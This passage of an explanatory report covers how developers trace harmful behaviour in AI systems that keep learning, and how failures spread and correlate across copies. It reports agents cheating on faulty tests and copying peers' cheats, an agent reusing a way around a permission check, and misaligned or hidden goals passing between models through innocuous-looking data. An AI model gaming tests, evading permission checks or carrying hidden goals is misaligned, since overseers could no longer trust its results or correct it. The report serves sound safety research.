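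The audit had detected real symptoms but attributed them to the wrong change. This is an easy mistake to make from outside, without a way to switch the change off and test again. Its author also thought that quality had begun to slip in February, before the first change that Anthropic identified. Most of the January session files were missing, so there was little to compare February with. The author may have been mistaken about this earlier decline, or it may have had a cause that nobody has found.

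### Why these causes could be found

Both companies found convincing causes, which is good evidence against the strongest version of the claim that nobody can trace failures in a changing system. But in all three investigations, the companies had advantages that others may lack. These cases also do not show how often investigators succeed, because companies are more likely to publish investigations they have solved.

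OpenAI could search for the word "goblin", but no single word would reveal a habit of giving slightly worse advice to older people. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which a judge model passed a hidden preference to another model through its scores alone. The part of the reward that carried the preference accounted for only a few per cent of the variation in the scores. Removing only that part stopped the preference from spreading in both of the settings tested. The rerun test can therefore find even a subtle cause in a reward, but only if somebody already suspects that reward and has the resources to train the model again.

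OpenAI also had answers from training and the scores they received, and Anthropic had a dated history of its own changes. A hospital or employer that buys an AI product usually has neither of these records.

Finally, only a few product changes at Anthropic caused the trouble, over 47 days. In that time, a system with a new checkpoint every five hours would go through about 225, each trained on different experiences. If every user had a separate system that learned from their conversations, there might be no common change to find.

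If the developer has saved every version, it can find the update that caused a fault even among a large number of them. It tests the middle version, discards the half of the list that can't contain the first faulty version, and repeats. This finds the first faulty version among 225 in eight rounds. But the method only works if the fault appears at one point and stays. If refusals of harmful requests weaken a little with each update, the search ends at whichever version happened to cross the investigator's threshold, even though that update weakened refusals no more than earlier ones did.

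### The cost of better records

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep full logs of what an agent read, wrote and did, along with a record of what changed in each version. The main drawbacks are the storage required and the risk to privacy. The paper reports that Anthropic kept conversations for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers have nothing stored. Under a 30-day limit, an investigator who learned of a harm six weeks later would have no conversation to rerun. The paper suggests a short default storage period, with longer ones after an incident or for riskier uses, such as financial decisions.

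Mahale finds a similar mismatch in the European Union's AI Act. Providers of high-risk systems will have to keep technical documentation for ten years but logs for a minimum of only six months. The Act specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification. Mahale also lists the likely cost of each kind of record, although no company has yet tried the full scheme. Recording how a system generates its random numbers would cost almost nothing if engineers plan for it, but it can't be added afterwards. Storing the probabilities behind each word would cost the most.

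A large company can afford to keep saved versions of a shared model. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Saving a checkpoint every five hours would produce about 3,500 terabytes in a year. Storing that much would cost about $70,000 a month, assuming a price of $20 per terabyte per month. Weights learned for individual users are harder to archive. If a million users each had 100 megabytes of personal weights, saving them daily would add 100 terabytes every day, and the archive might reveal a great deal about the users.

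Making exact reruns possible also slows a system down. In Thinking Machines' trial, an ordinary server completed 1,000 requests in 26 seconds. A version that always gave the same answer to the same request took 55 seconds at first and 42 after some improvement. If a developer used the slower version only for investigations, it could not exactly reproduce answers that the faster one had given.

Making one change at a time would have simplified all three investigations, but it slows development. Ten changes that each need a week of observation would take ten weeks. For changes to instructions or software, a developer can save most of that time by giving each change to a separately chosen random half of users and comparing the halves. Separating changes to training takes more computation, because each comparison requires training at least one more model. It may require several, since repeated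 training runs on the same data can produce models that differ widely in safety.

An investigator also needs the system to stay as it was when it failed. Mahale notes that the AI Act has required providers to investigate serious incidents involving high-risk systems since 2 August 2026. Until providers have informed the authorities, they must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A system that learns from use may alter itself in this way within hours. As soon as its provider hears of the incident, it would have to save a complete copy of the system, including the memory and the random state, before switching off learning or returning to an earlier version.

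## Tracing behaviour back to the data and experience behind it

Suppose a coding agent has started skipping backups, and an investigator has traced the habit to Tuesday's update. That update trained the model on 50,000 user sessions, and the developer wants to know which of them caused the habit.

If the agent had learned from stored notes instead, the developer could apply the rerun test to each note, as Qiu proposes in *Context Scaling* (2026). With 200 notes and 60 runs per note, that would take about 12,000 runs, which is tedious but possible. At the usual 5% significance level, about ten notes would seem to matter purely by chance, so the developer would have to retest every note that seemed to matter. Training examples are much harder to test this way, because removing one means retraining the model.

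### An average of four numbers

The average of 2, 4, 6 and 20 is 8. Without the 20 it is 4, so the 20 was raising the average by 4. Without the 2 it is 10, so the 2 was lowering it by 2. In general, removing x from n numbers with average m changes the average by (m − x)/(n − 1).

We can also estimate the effect without recalculating the average of the remaining numbers. We count the 20 as slightly less than a full number, see how fast the average falls, and extrapolate to removing the 20 completely. The average falls by about 0.03 when the 20 counts for 1% less, so the estimated total fall is 3. The true fall is 4, but the error shrinks as the data grows. With a thousand numbers, the estimate is off by only 0.1%.

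### Influence functions

An influence function applies this shortcut to a trained model. It estimates how the model's error on one answer would change if training had left out one example:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here z is the training example, z′ is the answer under investigation, and L measures the model's error at its final weights.

- ∇L(z) lists how fast the error on the training example grows as each weight rises. It shows which way the example was pulling the weights, and how hard.
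- H, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the average error on all the training data curves upward as the weights move away from their final values. The rest of the data holds some weights firmly in place and leaves others loose. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, therefore converts the example's pull into an estimate of how far the weights would move without it.
- ∇L(z′) converts that movement into a change in the error on the answer.

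Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the estimated rise in error from removing the example. A high positive score means the example helped produce the answer. The same method gives the shortcut's result for the four numbers. If the error is half the squared distance from the average, the pull of the 20 is 8 − 20 = −12 and the curvature is 1, so removing the 20 should change the average by −12/4 = −3.

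Measuring each training example's effect exactly would require retraining the model once per example. For a model that trains for a day on a million documents, that would take a million days, or about 2,700 years. Even the full formula takes too much computation, because H has an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion billion entries, so researchers use approximations.

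The method comes from 1970s statistics. According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017, and Grosse and colleagues first applied an approximation of it to large language models in 2023. The 2023 work suggested that the scores depended more on the text's surface features than on its meaning.

### How accurate the estimates are

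One way to check an attribution method is to remove random groups of training examples, retrain, and compare the real changes with the predicted ones. In *MAGIC* (2025), Ilyas and Engstrom removed random groups containing 1% of the data. Their predictions had a rank correlation with the real results (1 would be perfect) of 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a language model with two billion weights, fine-tuned to follow instructions. Older methods reached 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than chance on the language model.

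MAGIC is so accurate because it works backwards through every step of training, whereas the formula above uses only the final weights. But it needs a separate pass through the whole training run for each answer, and each pass takes about as much computation as the training itself. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation by studying combinations of answers in each pass (*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*). They have tested this only on small models, the larger of which has 92 million weights.

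Sindlinger and colleagues tested methods that need less computation by checking whether the highest-scoring training examples contain what the model learned. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without any sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only test questions that the original model got right and the retrained model got wrong, so the removed sentences must have made the difference. Then they looked for those sentences among the ten highest-scoring examples for each question.

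The results depended heavily on what the model had learned. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten examples contained the right pattern. For reflexives such as "himself", the best figure was 30%, and for facts it was 35%.

Some of the other examples were relevant too. "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts such as Paris being the capital of France, 66% of the top examples in one test mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite an experiment in which removing high-scoring indirect examples of a grammatical pattern reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. A low score on this test therefore partly reflects the fact that models learn from more than the obvious examples.

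### Matching text and estimating cause

Some tools search the training data for text similar to a model's answer. OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, finds passages in the answer that also appear word for word in the model's training data. BM25, a standard search-engine method, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight.

If a model's answer matches text in a training document, the model could have learned it there, but it might have given the same answer without that document. A document can also influence an answer without sharing any words with it. For example, a hiring tool could learn from thousands of past decisions to reject older applicants, even if no CV in the training data contains that instruction.

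Even so, matching text is often a good way to find likely causes. In experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues, the text-matching method BM25 found the right examples for reflexives every time, but it did worse than the best influence method on facts and on two of the other three grammatical patterns. It works best when the cause and the answer share rare words. An investigator can use either text matching or an influence method to list the examples that may have caused a behaviour, then retrain the model without them to see whether the behaviour disappears.

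### When many examples each suffice

The rerun test can miss a cause when another would have had the same effect, and training data is often repetitive. If fifty documents state the same fact and any ten would be enough to teach it, each has an influence close to zero, though together they are the whole cause. The usual accuracy score doesn't account for this. It assumes that a group's influence is the sum of its members' influences, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains.

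One remedy, which Qiu mentions for stored context, is to average each item's contribution over every order in which the items could have been added. Suppose either of two notes is enough to make an agent skip backups. Whichever note comes first gets all the credit, so each averages one half. This is a sensible way to share the credit, but the developer still has to delete both notes to stop the agent from skipping backups.

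Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured how repeating a fact in the training data affects the search for the documents that taught it. They fine-tuned a model with four billion weights on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so that the model could have learned them only from the planted documents. A method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when there was one per fact, but less than 10% when there were fifty. EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used, fell from 70% to 45%.

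Much of this failure could be repaired. Only a few tokens in each document state the fact, and the standard methods average their scores with those of all the other tokens. They also reduce the contribution of any token that the model already predicts confidently. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.99, its contribution is multiplied by 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, even if that token states the fact. When Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens, the share of documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. In one test with fifty documents per fact, the share found by a simple method rose from 1% to 100%.

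A good search can therefore find all the documents from which a model learned a fact, but it can't identify a decisive one, because the model would still have learned the fact if any one of them had been missing.

### When the order of experience matters

Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each training example moves it halfway towards the example's value. If the examples are 10 and then 2, the weight moves to 5 and then to 3.5. In the opposite order, it moves to 1 and then to 5.5. Without the 10, it would end at 1. The 10 therefore adds 2.5 to the final weight if it comes first and 4.5 if it comes last.

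The standard formula uses only the final weights, so it ignores the order of the training data. It also assumes that training has minimised the error, which is rarely true of large models. MAGIC accounts for order, but only because Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting weights and the order of the data. When these are not fixed, the same data can produce a different model each time, and an investigator can estimate only an example's average effect.

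A developer that logs every update could in principle replay them in order. But in a system that learns from use, removing one experience should also change later ones. For example, the simulated customer-service agent's first high rating for an unreasonable refund led it to grant more refunds, which could bring in more high ratings. If an investigator deletes the first rating but keeps the later ones it led to, the agent may learn the habit anyway, and the first rating will look unimportant. A correct test would have to simulate how customers would have reacted to a stricter agent.

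### Subliminal learning

Sometimes a person could read every training example and still not see the cause of a model's behaviour. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in a 2025 preprint that appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told GPT-4.1, the teacher, to love owls and then had it produce sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1, the student, on these numbers, which did not mention owls. The student then named its teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite. Preferences for trees passed on in the same way, and code worked as well as numbers.

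Harmful traits can also pass from a teacher model to a student model. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. One student's reply to a user who was fed up with her husband became the title of a Live Science article, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*.

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model, and they proved a theorem that helps explain why. Suppose both start with identical weights and the teacher takes one small training step that gives it a trait. If the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any subject, its weights cannot move against the teacher's step and will usually move partly along it. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, write the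 student's step as proportional to

JᵀJ · Δ

where Δ is the teacher's step and J describes how the outputs change as the weights move. The overlap between the two steps is then proportional to ‖JΔ‖². This is a square, so it is never negative, and it is positive whenever the teacher's step has changed the outputs that the student copies.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Both weights start at 0. The model's liking for owls equals a, and the numbers it writes depend on a + b. The teacher's training raises a to 1, so a + b also rises to 1. The student trains only on the numbers, which raises both weights equally until each reaches 0.5 and its numbers match the teacher's. The student then has half the teacher's liking for owls. In a different model, the liking might depend on a third weight that has no effect on the numbers, so training on them would leave the liking unchanged.

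As Zhang and Chen point out, the theorem guarantees only the direction of the first small step, while real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested a longer run. The teacher was a small network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The student started with the same weights as the teacher and learned to copy only the spare outputs, on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers removed the part of each update that pointed towards better digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student copied the spare outputs just as well.

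### How much a shared starting point matters

Later experiments have given conflicting results on when subliminal learning happens. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the model's standing instructions. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same instructions as in training, but in 12.9% when it had none. The rate before training was 8.9%.

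Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model. They also varied what teacher and student had in common. The table shows the share of students with a stronger preference for the teacher's favourite animal than any control student, and how much those students' preference typically rose. In all but the last row, teacher and student were both Pythia models with 160 million weights.

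| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither starting weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

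In this setting, the effect is much stronger when the teacher and student share a starting point, but it can occur without one. A shared starting point seemed to matter less when students learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next token. In that case, pairs of identical models had no consistent advantage. However, these were small models, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged their language skills.

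Tang and colleagues also found that the frequency of each number can carry part of the signal by itself. They replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that preserved only these frequencies. The random numbers still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers had destroyed the signal in earlier experiments with other models. A statistician might therefore notice something odd about some of these datasets, but could not tell from the numbers alone that they concerned owls.

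A search for the word "owl" would find nothing in this data. An influence function might give the number sequences high scores, but an investigator who read the sequences could easily dismiss the scores as an error. Investigators also can't always infer the teacher's trait from the student's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which tested preferences for 30 colours, found that a student can acquire a related preference more strongly than the one its teacher had.

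### Lineages of models and agents

The output of one AI system often becomes another's training data, memory or skill, so behaviour can pass from one to the other. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* compares two coding agents that discover the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record. The other saves it as a skill, gets high scores and uses it again, and a new model then trains on records of that agent's work. The new model may take the same shortcut without having seen the original task.

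OpenAI could trace the word "goblins" from one model to the next because it appeared in the training examples. Subliminal learning suggests that models could pass on other traits without any such evidence in those examples. Cloud and colleagues warn that a model misaligned at any point in development could pass its misalignment on to later versions through the data it generates, even if developers remove every obvious sign of it.

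However, two related models may share a fault because both trained on the same web page or received the same faulty reward signal, rather than because one inherited it from the other. To test for inheritance, a developer could train the later model twice from the same checkpoint, once on its predecessor's output and once on output from a model without the fault doing the same tasks. The owl experiment did this on a small scale, with the 12% group as the control. Testing all four links in a line of five models takes at least eight training runs, and more if the results vary by chance.

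### Provenance, planted causes and internal inspection

Developers can make tracing easier by recording provenance, meaning where each piece of data came from. For a training example, the record would show which model and version wrote it. For a skill, it would list the experiences and earlier notes the skill was built from. An investigator could then find everything that descends from a faulty version, whatever it looks like. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* argues for such records but does not test them. The results in the table give some support for keeping them, since traits can pass more easily between models that share the same starting weights, and the records would show developers which models do.

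Provenance records show how a model could have acquired a trait, but the developer must still test which of the possible ways was the actual one. The records may also be missing or false. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, told Live Science that someone could train a model with a hidden malicious goal and publish useful-looking data generated by it. If someone else then fine-tuned the same base model on that data, the resulting model could pick up the goal.

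A developer can plant known causes in the training data to learn how far to trust its tracing methods. It can add harmless invented facts, as Yu and colleagues did, and count how many of the relevant documents each method finds. If a method finds only 45% of them, its failure to find a cause in a real investigation is weak evidence that the cause is absent. These tests have already led to better methods. In one outside benchmark, the change to how methods treat confident tokens made them up to 4.9 times as good at predicting the results of retraining. But planted facts are easier to find than many real causes. BM25 did very well because the invented function names were so distinctive, and a gradual bias against older applicants would give it no such words to match.

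Inspecting a model can reveal a trait that is invisible in its training data. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, compared the numbers inside a model as it ran with and without an instruction to love a certain animal. The instruction shifted these internal numbers in a consistent direction, and training on the teacher's number sequences shifted the student's in nearly the same direction. Reversing the student's shift removed more than half of the behaviour, and adding the shift to a copy that had not been fine-tuned produced the preference. This is a rerun test inside the model, so it is evidence of cause as well as correlation.

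*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) goes further than Blank and colleagues, who knew which animal to look for. It identifies hidden traits from the change in the student's weights, using directions that correspond to words in the original model. The method doesn't need the training data, so it would help an investigator whose logs have expired. Inspection can also guide the search for training examples. *Concept Influence* (2026) measures an example's influence on a general behaviour instead of on one particular answer. Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of measure finds the examples behind a trait more directly.

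Most of this evidence concerns simple preferences that researchers introduced themselves. A preference for a particular animal is easy to name and may correspond to a single direction inside the model. A tendency to skip backups only when a deadline is close may not correspond to one direction, and an investigator would have to think of it before looking for it.

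## Correlated updates: why many copies can fail together

If a single coding agent learns to skip backups, one customer may lose some files, but an update that spreads the habit to a million copies exposes a million customers. The developer may then find the cause too late to help most of them.

Failures are correlated when one copy's failure makes another's more likely. Copies can fail together because a developer sent them all the same update. Products from different companies can also fail together if they use the same model or learned from the same data. Copies that learn from one another can also spread a behavior that no developer gave them.

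### How correlation changes the number of failures

Suppose there are N copies of a system, each with a probability p of failing in a given year, and r is the correlation between any two of them. If r is 0, the failures are independent. If r is 1, either every copy fails or none does. The expected number of failures is Np, whatever r is. But the variance, which measures how far the number tends to be from its average, is

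Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r)

Each of the N copies contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, plus r · p(1 − p) for each of the N − 1 other copies it can fail together with.

If each of a million copies has a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year (p), the average is 1,000 failures a year. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is about 32 when the correlation r is 0, about 3,160 when r is 0.01 and about 31,600 when r is 1. With independent failures, nearly every year has between 900 and 1,100. When r is 1, all million copies fail together in an average of one year in 1,000, and none fail in the remaining years. A correlation of 0.01 makes the standard deviation 100 times larger than it is with independent failures because a million copies form about 500 billion pairs.

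The correlation, r, doesn't determine how bad the worst year can be. Suppose the copies belong to 100 separate groups of 10,000, and the members of a group always fail together. Then r is about 0.01, and a typical bad year has 10,000 failures. But r is also about 0.01 if the copies usually fail independently and a shared fault disables all of them once in 100,000 years. The average and standard deviation are the same in both cases, but the worst likely disaster is 100 times larger in the second.

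Adding more copies can't remove the risk that many fail together. If each of N copies fails with probability p, and the failures of any two copies have a positive correlation r, the variance of the share that fail is p(1 − p) · ((1 − r)/N + r). As N grows, (1 − r)/N shrinks towards zero but r stays, so the variance never falls below p(1 − p)r. Ross, So and colleagues derive the same minimum for AI trading agents in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026). They estimate that even an unlimited mixture of the seven models they tested would keep about half of a single model's variance in the trades that price errors didn't explain.

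### Insurance and early warnings

An insurer relies on its customers not all claiming at once. Suppose each failure costs $10,000 and claims from a million customers average $10 million a year. If failures are independent, a premium of $11 per customer covers the claims in all but about one year in 1,000. If r is 1, any claims all come in the same year, and the possible bill is $10 billion, or about 900 years of premiums.

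Insurers normally protect themselves by covering largely unrelated risks, such as houses on different coasts. But a hospital in Ohio and a bank in Spain may use the same AI model. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that a fault in one provider's model can simultaneously affect every insured company that uses it. According to The Decoder, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million but not a thousand or more claims at once.

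Insurers are already limiting their exposure. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, cites a report from April 2026 that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Correlated losses are part of the reason, but CSIS considers it more fundamental that insurers can't see which models their customers use or how the customers control them. Insurers could exclude only losses that begin with a faulty model from an outside provider, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that they could not enforce such a clause without logs that let them trace the error to its source.

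Correlation also makes it harder to learn from early accidents. If 1,000 independent failures are spread over a year, about three happen each day. A developer that needs two weeks to find and fix a shared weakness will see about 40 failures and prevent about 960. If all the copies fail in the same hour, nobody can use the first failure to prevent the rest.

A long period without accidents is also less reassuring when copies are correlated. For estimating p, N correlated copies are equivalent to only N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. For a million copies with r at 0.01, that is about 100, and adding more copies cannot raise it above 1/r, which is also 100. If r is 1, a year of safe use by a million copies is no better evidence of safety than a year of safe use by one.

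A shared fault doesn't always cause harm everywhere at once. If every copy of an agent skips backups, customers lose data only when something else goes wrong, which happens on different days for different customers. Everyone else can then learn of the fault from the first few losses. If the update itself does the damage, they have much less time to react.

### CrowdStrike's faulty file

The failure of CrowdStrike's security software in July 2024 shows how quickly one update can cause damage, although it had nothing to do with an AI system learning. The company's software includes a sensor, a program that watches each customer's computer for attacks. CrowdStrike often sends the sensors small files describing new patterns to look for.

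On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file. According to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a bug in an automatic checker let the file through. When the sensors loaded the file, they tried to read memory outside the permitted area, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The disruption was still severe because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update* (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024) lists airlines, banks and emergency services among those affected. Delta Air Lines alone reportedly cancelled more than 5,500 flights.

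Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not restart the ones that had crashed. Some recovered after several reboots. Others needed an administrator to repair them in person, which took an average of 15 minutes, according to Dark Reading. Repairing every affected device this way would have taken about 2.1 million hours. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of the sensors were back online after ten days.

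CrowdStrike had trusted the file partly because four earlier ones of the same type had worked. Millions of computers may have run those files without trouble, but that amounted to only four trials of whether a new file would be safe. The company released new versions of the sensor in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind. After the outage, it promised to release the small files in stages too.

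Differences between computers limited the damage. Macs and Linux machines kept working, as did Windows computers that were offline during the 78 minutes, so a business with a mix of systems could still use some of its computers.

A shared update to an AI model usually affects some users more than others. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update reached all ChatGPT users, but whether it harmed someone depended on what that person asked and whether they acted on the flattery, so the correlation between users' failures was well below 1. With so many users, even a low correlation could mean a very large number of bad answers in the same few days.

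### Different models with the same errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much customers can protect themselves from correlated failures by choosing AI products from different companies. They used data from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and the other with 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

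On the smaller leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random errors would have matched a third of the time. On the larger leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Suppose a company asks two models every question and has an employee check the answer whenever they disagree. If the models' errors were random, the employee would check two-thirds of the questions that both models got wrong. At 60% agreement, the employee would check only 40% of them.

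Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

Ross and colleagues found the same link with ability in a simulated stock market. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they found no clear effect of sharing a provider, but with only 21 pairs of models to compare, they could easily have missed a small effect.

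The 60% doesn't measure how often two models are wrong on the same question, so it is not the r in the formula. Some of the agreement may also come from the questions, since two models with nothing in common could both choose an especially plausible wrong answer. Still, the customer has the same problem whether the models learned an error from shared data or made it independently.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score 60 CVs for 30 jobs, then simulated employers who interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interviews would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When the employers used a variety of language models, about 20% of applicants got none. If all the employers used one model and the same job description, their rankings would be identical and 75% of applicants would get none. Some of these rejections may be correct because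 the applicant is unsuitable for the job. But if an update made a shared model unfair to older applicants, they would face the same unfairness at every employer that used it.

Different models can also fail together because they read the same false information. In the simulated market, Ross and colleagues gave every trading agent eight comments claiming that the share's estimated value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders except the market maker were AI agents, average price errors were five to seven times as large as with random traders, for all three models tested. When the information was accurate, the same agents kept prices closer to the true value than random traders did, so similar behaviour can also be useful.

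### Habits that spread between agents

Agents can also become more alike by reading one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of which used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong result, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example with code that recognised the test's input and returned the wrong number the test expected.

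When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In other experiments, agents worked in teams of 4 or 16 and could read a record of their teammates' programs, each labelled as accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Because the teammates were real agents, the teams without a cheat may have had problems on which cheating was harder.

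Vaid therefore also planted accepted cheats in the record and varied their number. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| gpt-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

The high starting rate for gpt-5.6-luna fits another of Vaid's results. Reading that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted was often enough to make a single agent cheat, even with no example to copy.

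Rejecting a cheat didn't reliably stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then read the record cheated. Agents seem to take the label as permission and learn how to cheat from the code, so a rejection removes only the permission. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, only 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it.

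Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far a single cheat could spread. Each agent could read its six neighbours' latest programs, which were unlabelled. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. In the first round after the cheat appeared, 11% of the other agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, the final rate was 12%.

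A faulty update sent to every copy leaves no time to contain it, unlike a habit that spreads gradually from neighbour to neighbour.

The experiments do not show that the habit lasts. The agents' weights never changed. Among agents given a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if their earlier record had been empty. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the lower figure. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

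Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. This result may not hold for related models or other tasks, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Outside controlled experiments, it is harder to tell whether agents influenced one another or were already alike. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that used exploits suggested by other agents on a message board. It cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so reading it may have changed their behaviour less than it seems.

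Systems that learn after release could make this influence last. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that copies will share a memory bank or even weight updates, because passing on every lesson in conversation would be inefficient. Several copies of Claude Code can already read the same file of project instructions. If they also write to such a file, a bad lesson learned by one agent can reach others that never interacted with it. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that shared training data could pass on traits even less visibly.

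### Shared repairs

The connections that spread faults also spread repairs. When a provider corrects a fault in a shared model, every company that adopts the corrected version benefits, as *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out. OpenAI took about 24 hours to return all ChatGPT users to the earlier version of GPT-4o. If each user's model had been trained separately, OpenAI would have needed to find and repair the fault in each one.

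Shared learning can also make failures rarer. Suppose a million separate copies each have a 0.1% chance of failing in a year, and sharing what they learn from their mistakes would cut that chance to 0.02%. The expected number of failures would fall from 1,000 to 200, even if those failures were more likely to happen at the same time. This is an improvement when the harm is small and repairable, such as a badly formatted report.

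A repair has to reach the system. Many of the computers that crashed in July 2024 could not download a corrected file because they could not start normally. An AI agent that had learned a bad behavior could usually still receive updates, unless it had damaged its own connection or the customer had turned updates off. Somebody also has to notice the fault, and people are slower to notice flattery or unfair rejections than a computer crash.

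### Separate learning and traceability

Separate learning confines a bad lesson to one user, but it also gives every copy its own history to trace.

Evidence about a shared update accumulates quickly. Suppose an update raises an agent's failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2% of tasks. If customers give the agent a million tasks a day, failures rise from about 1,000 to 2,000 a day, and the developer can compare the rates before and after the update. If a single customer's agent learned the same flaw and did 50 tasks a day, it would fail about once every 10 days instead of once every 20. Detecting such a difference requires 23,500 runs of the changed version, which would take 470 days of this customer's normal use.

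Such an agent is also difficult to test in advance. Developers can invent a large set of memories for a test, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that they probably cannot reproduce the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real use.

A compromise is to let copies learn together within separate groups. The table shows the effect on a million copies, assuming that each has a 0.1% chance of failing in a year, members of a group always fail together, and groups fail independently.

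| Number of groups | Copies in each group | Standard deviation of yearly failures | Histories to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 31,600 | 1 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 3,160 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 32 | 1,000,000 |

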